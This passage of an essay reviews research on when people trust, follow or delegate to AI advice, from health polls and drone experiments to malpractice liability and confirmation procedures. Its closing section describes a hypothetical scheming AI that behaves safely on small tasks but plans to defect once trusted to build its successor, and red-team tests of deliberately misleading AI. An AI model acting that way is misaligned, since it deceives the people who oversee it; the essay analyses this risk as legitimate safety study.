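The 51 per cent seems too high to be a share of all adults. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 20 per cent of 1,397 adults polled two months later had ever used AI for medical advice. CIDRAP's *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice* cites a Pew poll in which 22 per cent used chatbots for health information. Both figures are well below 51 per cent, even though they should include many people who asked only about something minor. The web address of the summary by SSRS, which ran the Ohio State survey, suggests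 that the 51 per cent covers only people who use AI. But 27 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents said they had never used AI, and half of the rest would be about 37 per cent of adults, still well above the figures in the other polls. If the 51 per cent covers only people who use AI for health, it amounts to about one adult in ten, which fits the other polls.

It is also unclear what counted as relying on AI for a decision. The most common uses in the Ohio State survey were understanding symptoms before deciding whether to seek care (62 per cent) and explaining a test result or diagnosis (44 per cent). Only 25 per cent had used AI to compare treatments or help decide on one. A man who reads that his cough is probably viral and stays at home has made a health decision without a doctor, though he may think he only looked something up. A patient can do the same while objecting to her hospital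 using AI on her, which is closer to what the question about her care covered.

Quinnipiac University asked how much of the time people could trust information generated by AI. Three per cent answered almost all of the time, 18 per cent most of the time, 49 per cent only some of the time, and 27 per cent hardly ever. The answers had been nearly identical eleven months earlier (Quinnipiac University, 2025). Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic they were curious about rose from 37 to 51 per cent, so people can evidently use AI more without trusting it more. Those who asked AI for medical advice may still be the people who trust it, because their share was about the same as the share who trusted AI at least most of the time (21 per cent).

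The pollsters also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone, 14 per cent would rely on a human alone, and 81 per cent wanted both. One of the professors who worked on the poll sees this as a lack of trust in AI. It could equally be a sensible wish for a second reader who might catch the first one's mistakes. The pollsters didn't ask whose reading should count if the two disagreed, which would have shown how willing people were to defer.

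### Which tasks people would hand over

Software agents can now carry out tasks as well as advise on them, so people also have to decide what to delegate. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July. Each participant considered nine tasks, each from a different area of life, and said how much of the task an AI should do if it could do all of it. The participants were unusually favourable to AI, since all had used it before and 62 per cent had a positive attitude to it.

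| Area | Would delegate the entire task | Would delegate none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 25.3% | – |
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Workplace | 11.1% | – |
| Physical health | 10.4% | – |
| Mental health | 10.0% | 31.8% |

People were less willing to delegate health tasks than travel bookings to AI, as we would expect if higher stakes made them reluctant. But they were about as reluctant to delegate creative work, where mistakes rarely harm anyone. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), participants wanted AI to do an average of 1.93 for creative work and 1.95 for physical health. Something besides the stakes must explain their reluctance to delegate creative work. They may enjoy doing it themselves, since participants who feared that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted to delegate less.

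Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much the result of each task affected the participant's own long-term well-being or identity, and the well-being of people they cared about. Neither answer predicted how much participants would delegate, once the researchers accounted for trust in the AI, the area of life and several other factors. Trust was by far the strongest predictor, and each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about half a point more delegation. But adjusting for trust could hide an effect of the stakes, because people may trust AI less with a task when more depends on it.

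When participants described in their own words how they wanted an AI to work, 66 per cent of the answers asked for help or collaboration and 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task itself. A quarter asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Only 8.8 per cent of answers explicitly reserved a review or a final say like this. Perhaps participants assumed they would have one, or cared less about it than the polls suggest. They were also describing imaginary agents, so they risked nothing by granting them more or less freedom.

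### Following a chatbot's advice

The best evidence about real decisions comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the study, 2,302 British adults each talked to the chatbot GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about their hobbies. Two or three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

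So did 59.5 per cent of the control group, which makes the headline figure less impressive. Some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or counted something they were going to do anyway. The 16-point difference between the groups is better evidence that people take advice on personal problems seriously. It doesn't show that they prefer a chatbot's advice to a person's, because nobody in the study talked to a human adviser.

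Unlike most experiments on AI advice, this one involved participants' real problems. The researchers measured the severity of each problem by combining the participant's rating with one from an AI system that read the conversation. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems. They were least likely to follow it when they rated the problem as very severe, but even then 62 per cent did.

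A severe problem can lead to low-stakes advice. For example, a chatbot might tell someone with a failing marriage to go for more walks. The researchers therefore also had AI systems rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the advised action was. More than 60 per cent of participants followed advice in the "high" and "very high" stakes categories. The researchers found no clear relation between the stakes and whether people followed the advice, but the estimate leaned towards people following it less often at higher stakes, and a modest decline remains possible.

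Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences. But higher stakes are usually a reason to check advice more carefully rather than to reject it, so their result alone doesn't show bad judgement. Participants had at least two weeks to ask a doctor or a friend, and those with serious problems may have been the most likely to do so. The researchers also couldn't assign problems at random, so people with serious problems may have differed from the others in ways that affected what they did.

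Following advice about a problem brought no more benefit than following advice about a hobby. In both groups, people who followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who didn't. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had chatted about hobbies, but this difference was gone by the second session.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or of a cartoon turtle. Unlike most real problems, these questions have answers that a researcher can check. They picked details that people seldom write about online, so that the AI system they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six such questions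 each and could decline to answer any of them.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | None | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | None | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% |
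| 2 | 10 cents a question | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | 10 cents a question | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | None | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | 10 cents a question | 39% | 7% |

In the first three rows, and throughout experiments 2 and 3, people with access to AI saw its answer only if they asked for it. In experiment 4 the answer appeared automatically, and the results were similar. Access to AI also made people more confident and less accurate. In experiment 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of questions answered correctly fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

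Financial incentives didn't bring the rate of "I don't know" answers back to its former level. Based on the figures for experiment 3, where every question came with an on-screen reminder of the payment rule, the average participant without AI lost about 3 cents over the six questions. The average participant with AI lost about 36 cents, but could have avoided any loss by answering "I don't know" every time.

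The money made people slightly more willing to say "I don't know" in experiments 3 and 4. It also reduced their requests for AI advice, from 5.4 of the six questions to 4.9 in experiment 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in experiment 3. The researchers assigned the payments at random, so this is fairly direct evidence that personal stakes can make people less willing to use AI. Participants may have distrusted the AI more when money was at stake, or tried harder to remember the film. They still asked for advice on most of the questions, and a 10-cent payment is weak evidence of how they would behave with their savings at risk.

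Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong. But whether it was sensible depends on what participants could have known. Nobody told them that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail, and most people's experience would suggest that chatbots are good at answering questions about films. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading AI systems, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. A participant who expected the AI to be right more than half the time had good reason to answer. If she made a mistake, it was to assume that an AI would be reliable on details like the colour of a turtle.

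Relying on the AI is harder to excuse when people already knew the right answer. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer of them right, so some must have replaced an answer they remembered correctly with the AI's.

### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants pretended to operate an armed drone. They saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had shown. A humanoid robot agreed with half of the answers and disagreed with the other half, at random. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

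In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and went against their first judgement about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent at first to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* reports that two-thirds of subjects let the AI influence them. The percentages in the paper are somewhat lower and count decisions rather than people. In a second experiment with virtual robots, people again reversed most of the decisions the robot disputed.

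The figures for the first experiment imply that participants abandoned about 72 per cent of their wrong answers and 53 per cent of their right ones, so they had some sense of when they had made a mistake. But most of their first answers were right, so the robot still made their answers worse overall. Participants also underrated themselves. Their average initial confidence was 55 out of 100, and they gave way more often when they were less sure. Someone who thinks she is barely better than chance has little reason to overrule a machine that seems competent, and participants who rated the robot as more intelligent did give way more.

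The danger in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment was hypothetical, but they reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and participants said they took the task seriously. The results show that a life-or-death setting isn't enough to make people stand by their own judgement. Because everyone faced the same scenario, the experiment can't show whether people would have resisted the robot more or less if the stakes had been low.

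Doctors have also been swayed by advice they thought little of. In a 2021 experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with the help of advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it had the AI label, while physicians with less experience of reading X-rays didn't. Wrong advice made the diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had.

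### Why use and trust come apart

People may use AI because it is cheap and always available, whatever they think of it. Fortune suggests that the price of a financial adviser deters younger adults, and the differences between age groups are consistent with this. Among those who sought guidance, 14 per cent of Gen Z adults had consulted an adviser and about a quarter had used AI, compared with 55 and 7 per cent of baby boomers. But young people are also more used to the technology. Differences by financial circumstances give the price explanation less support. Kemp reports that 14 per cent of the people the survey classed as financially stressed had used an adviser, compared with 60 per cent of those it classed as fulfilled. The gap in AI use was much smaller (21 per cent against 15) than would be expected if the stressed were using AI in place of an adviser. They turned to their families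 instead (43 per cent against 19).

Cost also doesn't explain why people follow an AI's advice, only why they ask for it. The British participants talked to a chatbot because the researchers arranged it, and they could ignore its advice. In the film experiments, saying "I don't know" was free and took less work than asking.

A better explanation is that people who consult an AI don't feel that they are handing over the decision. The woman with back pain might refuse to let an AI decide on her operation, but then ask one to explain her scan and arrive at the surgeon's office with her mind made up. Most of the health uses in the Ohio State survey were of this kind, and in the meta-analysis of aversion to AI, people hardly objected to systems with limited autonomy. An adviser can still have a great deal of influence when people keep the final say. In the drone experiment, participants made every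 decision themselves but reversed more than half of the ones the robot disputed. This explanation fits the evidence but hasn't been tested directly, because none of these studies asked people afterwards who they thought had made the decision.

The fluency of AI answers may also matter. A chatbot answers almost any question in confident, well-formed sentences, and Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that such answers make people quicker to think they know enough. The jump in confidence in their second experiment is consistent with this, but they did not test a hesitant AI or an equally wrong human, so any answer at all might have had the same effect. People can also give way to an AI that is hardly fluent, since the robot in the drone experiment gave no reasons and used short phrases such as "I don't agree". When an AI does give reasons, people notice how good they are. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues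 (2026), in *Tailored to you*, cite an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

The polls may create part of the gap by asking about AI in general. In a survey by AP-NORC, 52 per cent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good to society over the next decade, and 14 per cent expected more good than harm. Someone can give a gloomy answer to that question because of jobs or elections and still ask a chatbot about a rash. Quinnipiac University found that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 per cent expected more good, but people were almost evenly divided on health care (45 against 43), where mistakes can be much more serious. General wording can't be the whole explanation, because Gallup asked specifically about managing money and still found that only 3 per cent had great confidence in AI.

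People's answers do predict what they do when the question is specific enough. In the British study, participants' intention to follow the advice, which they stated straight after the conversation, strongly predicted whether they later reported following it. Polls of the whole public about AI also mix people who use it every day with people who never have, and familiarity seems to change opinions. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, and found that how competent and useful it seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, though people who like delegating may have tried it sooner.

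## What would make people rely on AI for important decisions

Many people already act on what a chatbot tells them, and participants in the drone experiment deferred to a robot whose advice was random. So it isn't always hard to get people to rely on AI, and it is worth doing only when the AI is reliable enough to justify it. The woman with back pain should prefer an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time to a surgeon who is right 85 per cent of the time, but she knows those figures only because they are given in the example. A real patient, company board or government would need evidence of how often the AI and the human expert are right.

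### A record of past cases

Goldman thought that a track record may be the best evidence a novice can have about an expert. An AI can build one kind of record by answering thousands of test questions in an afternoon, but a patient would learn more from its record on real cases like hers.

Suppose an AI has advised on n independent cases without a single failure. If its true failure rate were f, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives, when f is small,

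f ≈ 3/n.

If an AI handles n cases without a failure, statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. An AI with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through all n cases. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 cases with no failures, or about 475 with one failure.

The number of cases a patient needs depends on what she could lose. If she can safely walk away, her trust threshold is L / (L + G), where L is the possible loss and G is the gain, so the failure rate has to be below G / (L + G). She then needs about 3(L + G)/G cases without a failure, which is 30 if the possible loss is nine times the gain and 300 if it is 99 times. Unfortunately, decisions that could ruin someone require the most evidence, but they tend to be rarer than minor ones, so there are fewer cases to learn from.

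Surgeons perform enough spinal fusions to supply 300 cases, though the result of each takes months or years to become clear. A company that makes two large acquisitions a year would need 150 years, and a government that considers going to war once a decade would need 3,000. Companies could pool their records, but their cases may not be independent. If fifty acquisitions succeed during the same boom, they are weak evidence of how well the AI's advice would work in a recession.

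Another problem with slow results is that the developer will probably have replaced the AI by the time they arrive, so they will only show how well the old AI did. Results also show only what happened after the choice someone made. If a government stays out of a war on an AI's advice, nobody finds out how the war would have gone.

A patient without a safe option needs evidence that the AI is right more often than her surgeon, even if its failure rate is above 1 per cent. This evidence isn't easy to get either. Suppose both assess the same patients, their mistakes are independent, and researchers later learn the right answers. The researchers would need about 700 patients to have a four-in-five chance of showing that an AI with 90 per cent accuracy beats a surgeon with 85 per cent.

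In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden discusses how AI could build a track record on rare questions. ("Epistemics" here means how people work out what is true.) He notes that developers can check forecasts about next month against events, but have no such data for forecasts more than a year ahead. His suggestions include finding out which kinds of argument make shorter forecasts accurate, then relying on those for longer ones. He also suggests training an AI only on text more than 3 or 30 years old, then asking it about events that have happened since.

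The second idea could produce hundreds of long-range forecasts that can be checked immediately, but developers would have to keep later information out of the training data, which is hard because websites update old articles. An AI trained on nothing later than 1996 would also be a different system from the one advising a minister today, so its record would mostly be evidence about the method.

### How people form their opinion of an AI

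Most people will judge an AI by their own experience of it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 participants used what appeared to be a single AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The researchers scripted its answers to fix its accuracy on each task. Participants repeatedly chose whether to accept its answer or act independently. Their beliefs about its accuracy were the main predictor of their choice, and their confidence in themselves mattered less.

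This is encouraging because evidence of accuracy can change what people do. But participants adjusted their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence justified. Suppose a patient's surgeon is right 85 per cent of the time, and her first impression of an AI is equivalent to having seen it get seven out of ten cases right. If she then sees it get the next ten right, she should expect it to be right 17 times in 20, or 85 per cent of the time, the same as her surgeon. If she adjusts only half as much, her estimate will rise from 70 to 77.5 per cent and she will still prefer the surgeon.

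Participants also carried their opinions from one task to the next. If someone's final estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher on one task, their first estimate on the next was 3 or 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would form a new opinion for each task. That seems too strict, since a system that is bad at one thing may well be bad at others. Still, it would be risky to judge an AI's medical advice by its grammar. None of the three tasks had high stakes, so the experiment doesn't show whether people are more careful about carrying over their opinions when their health is at risk.

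A developer could also get people to rely on an AI by making it more persuasive. Whether this helps them depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose the woman with back pain would be right 70 per cent of the time by herself. An AI that always persuades her and is right 90 per cent of the time would raise her accuracy by 20 percentage points. If the AI is right only half the time about her condition, it would lower her accuracy by 20 points, and she may not know how accurate it is for patients like her.

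Finnveden therefore wants AI systems to be better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. He suggests checking this by having people talk to an AI about a subject, then testing whether they answer related questions better or worse than before. The AI in the film experiments would have failed this test, because people with access to it became more confident and less accurate. An AI adviser that passed would be much more justified in trying to persuade patients, though it should still leave them free to refuse.

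### Shared reasons and shared values

Many important decisions depend partly on values, and an AI's record of correct answers doesn't show whether it shares the user's values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues tested whether people prefer an adviser that reaches the same decision as they do or one that reasons as they do. The 121 participants, from the US and the UK, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas.

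One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a presentation for work. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the first chatbot recommended the party because being there shows care. The second also recommended the party, but because going would strengthen the participant's reputation. The third appealed to the participant's concern for others but recommended staying at home, arguing that a friendship lasts better if people don't overextend themselves.

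Participants chose the third kind of adviser 40 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the first and 29 per cent for the second. Perhaps they wanted someone who shared their values to argue against their inclination. But the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire. Some people who value friendship may have wanted to stay at home anyway, in which case the third adviser agreed with them.

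The preference for the third adviser disappeared when participants considered using the chatbots for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. This time they could also refuse all three. For the same six tasks, they refused to consult any chatbot 12 per cent of the time and refused to let any chatbot act 38 per cent of the time. They refused to let one act about as often in personal matters (37 per cent) as in tasks that affected other people (40 per cent). People can therefore refuse to let an AI act for them even when it shares their values.

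An AI that speaks for a patient who can no longer speak for herself would need to know her values and have her permission. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people aged 40 or over trained an AI agent to decide whether doctors should try to restart their heart. Participants and the agent agreed 86.7 per cent of the time across five scenarios, which ranged from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live while relatives disagreed about what to do. By comparison, the researchers cite evidence that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

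The comparison is less favourable to the AI than it looks, because participants had told the agent what they wanted in the same session, whereas a human proxy may be trying to recall a conversation from years ago. An agent might also score well by guessing what most people want, for example resuscitation after an infection but not in the last weeks of a terminal illness. A better test would have the agent and a relative predict the same patient's wishes, and would score the unusual wishes separately.

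Even so, six of the 15 participants had reason to take the idea seriously, because they couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Some participants saw the agent as a way to work out their own wishes or defend them against relatives. Others would let it act as their proxy if a human approved its decisions. Sim and colleagues concluded that the most promising role was an advocate that learns a person's preferences over time and speaks up for them, which would leave the decision with people.

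### Sharing the decision with an AI

People may accept an AI's judgement more readily if they can change it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, and that allowing larger adjustments made little difference. Participants also forecast better, because the option to adjust led them to use the algorithm, whose forecasts were better than their own. This is less help when the choice is yes or no, as it is for a woman with back pain deciding whether to have an operation.

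The hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure from *Beyond AI advice*, suits yes-or-no decisions. If a person and the AI disagree, a second person decides. Neither person sees the AI's answer before giving their own, so nobody has to judge whether the AI's advice is good.

*Beyond AI advice* tested this on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfakes and whether offenders would be rearrested. In every dataset, combining the answers in this way was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide. The improvement averaged 4.45 percentage points and ranged from 0.2 to 6.6.

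The improvement came from cases where the AI contradicted people, because they often reject its advice even when it is right. In 21 of 100 typical cases, the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice accepted it in about 7 of those cases, whereas a second person who hadn't seen it gave the right answer in about 15. In another 13 cases, the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People who saw the advice kept their own answer in 10 of those, whereas the second person was right in about 6. Compared with ordinary advice, the confirmation tree therefore gains about 8 cases and loses about 4. It would do worse than ordinary advice if the AI were often wrong.

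If the AI and two surgeons made their mistakes independently, the first surgeon and the AI would disagree about 22 per cent of patients. Letting the second surgeon settle those disagreements would make the final answer right 95 per cent of the time, more often than the AI or either surgeon alone. The hospital would have to pay the second surgeon for those patients, and in the ten data sets the share of cases that needed a second person ranged from 22 to 49 per cent. The second person also has to be competent, because this method did worse than showing people the AI's advice when the person settling disagreements was among the least accurate.

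The patient would still have to consent, but at least one surgeon would have reached the recommendation without the AI's influence. That might reassure people who object to a machine deciding, though the researchers only recombined people's existing answers and didn't ask anyone how they felt about the procedure. All their questions also had a right answer, so the results are weak evidence about decisions that depend on values.

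Getting the same answer from an AI twice adds little evidence that the answer is right, although asking again is cheaper than getting a second opinion. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and repeats its answer 98 per cent of the time when right and 95 per cent when wrong. Hearing the same answer twice then raises the chance that it is right from 90 to only 90.3 per cent, by the formula for a second surgeon's agreement. Agreement from an equally accurate and fully independent adviser would raise it to 98.8 per cent. Asking again is more useful when the answer changes, since the chance that the first one was right then falls to 78 per cent.

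An AI from another company may give a more independent second opinion, but it may have learned from much of the same material. A second surgeon is also less independent if he consults the same AI before giving his opinion. Engelland (2026), in *AI as executive advisor*, warns that executives can easily ignore a single AI's answer when they dislike it, or exploit it when it suits them, and recommends a panel of AI personas that disagree with each other. Such a panel might raise an objection the executive had missed, but if one model plays all the personas, their agreement shouldn't count as several independent opinions.

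### Doctors, AI and the courts

Whether a patient benefits from AI also depends on how her doctor uses it, and doctors have to think about being sued. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten physicians interviewed worried about relying too much on an AI without thinking critically, which could amount to negligence. One said that responsibility for prescribing a drug is "still 100% on me". In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians who handle emergencies instead feared legal trouble if they disagreed with an AI's recommendation, especially if the recommendation was in the patient's records.

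Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the second worry is better founded. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 laypeople judged imaginary lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used, 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it.

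The formula for the pension trustee shows what this does to a radiologist's incentives. If she loses 50 per cent of lawsuits after agreeing with an AI that was wrong, and 75 per cent after overruling one that was right, she protects herself best by agreeing whenever its chance of being right is above

50 / (50 + 75) = 40 per cent.

A doctor has even more reason to agree with the AI when it reports a problem, because a false alarm usually leads to further tests rather than a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, points out that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of tests they may not need, and everyone pays for them.

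Jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist when they knew that the AI made mistakes. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Members of the same team later ran an experiment with 282 participants. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in her duty if she read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent if she had also read it beforehand.

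The confirmation tree also requires reading the scan first, so this habit could protect the patient and the doctor. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), physicians said they wanted to consult a colleague about an AI's output and record that they had agreed, which comes close to adding the second person as well. But AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses something.

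Jurors may judge treatment differently from diagnosis. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) had members of the public in the US and Germany and a group of German doctors read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one, her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment had harmed her. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

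| What the AI recommended and what the doctor did | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Different dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Different dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting the AI's advice when that advice matched standard care. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made little difference to their judgments. The German doctors' judgments matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts usually leave the question to a jury. The American results repeated those of a 2021 study.

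These were single short stories, without the lawyers and deliberation of a real trial. But if real courts behave the same way, doctors have a reason to follow an AI that recommends standard treatment, whether or not it is trustworthy. This legal pressure could make doctors rely on AI more without giving patients any better reason to rely on it. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong would reduce that pressure and leave doctors freer to use their own judgement.

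### AI advice to governments

Governments may soon have to decide how far to rely on AI for decisions that affect everyone. Finnveden fears they will make avoidable mistakes if they lack good AI advice or ignore it. He argues that hardly any powerful people want AI systems to seize control or humanity to die out, so if either happens, it will probably be because they misjudged the risk. He would more than halve his personal estimate of the risk of an AI takeover if he thought people would judge that risk reasonably well, though his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

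Competition could also push people to rely on AI. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that as AI systems become more capable, people who refuse to defer to them will fall further behind. It discusses an extreme form of deference, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing the dangers and making strategic decisions. The essay estimates that if the first such systems are good enough and have a lead of about a month over rivals, their chance of managing those dangers is perhaps more than 90 per cent.

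That figure doesn't cover whether the first systems are scheming, meaning secretly working towards aims of their own, which is what a cautious minister would most want to know. The essay mostly assumes that someone has separately made sure they aren't. It also says that handing over in a rush "poses huge risks" and that more time would be much better. Its proposals are meant to make deference safer if people have to defer, so they don't show that anyone should defer to today's systems.

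The case for reluctance is that nobody can yet verify that an AI is honest, and a clean record may not prove it. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* discusses an AI that performs six-month tasks safely but plans to defect once people trust it to create its successor. The writer hopes that developers could detect such a plan. Until they can, 300 clean cases on small decisions are weak evidence of how an AI would act on a large one, because an honest AI and one waiting to defect would both produce them.

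Suppose a minister is right 70 per cent of the time and an honest AI is right 90 per cent of the time, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI will mislead her on the most important decisions. If a deliberate deception did no more harm than an honest mistake, she should still follow the AI, which would be right 85.5 per cent of the time. Counting the harm of an honest mistake as 1 and of a deception as m, the AI's expected harm is

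0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05m,

compared with 0.30 if she decides alone. She should therefore decide alone if a deception would be more than about four times as harmful as an honest mistake. It could easily be, since a scheming AI would choose its moment, and could mislead every ministry that used it at once. As with the financial adviser on commission, higher stakes would then justify more reluctance because they raise the chance of being misled.

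The 5 per cent is invented, and the disagreement is largely about what the real figure is and how anyone could find out. Finnveden also takes the danger of deception seriously, and suggests having one team make an AI as subtly misleading as possible, then seeing whether people who take its advice notice. If they make terrible forecasts, governments should assume that a scheming AI could fool them as well. He would also like organisations with different political loyalties to check the same AI, or to train their own and see whether the answers converge. A government and its opposition might both believe a forecast if their separate AIs had both reached it and were independent enough.

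Leaders may be more willing to agree to use AI before they know what its answers will be. Finnveden thinks people will support a new way of finding the truth while they expect it to confirm what they already believe, and may oppose it once they learn that it won't. A cabinet could therefore agree in advance which forecasts it will ask for, who will check them, and what it will do if the AI and its human advisers disagree.

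People could also defer to AI on some questions and not others. The Redwood essay says this will probably be important well before they defer to it fully. It proposes keeping people in charge of long-run decisions about values, such as how the world should be governed. If an AI's earlier forecasts had proved accurate, a finance minister could use its forecast of how a tax would affect employment and still decide for herself whether the jobs were worth the money.
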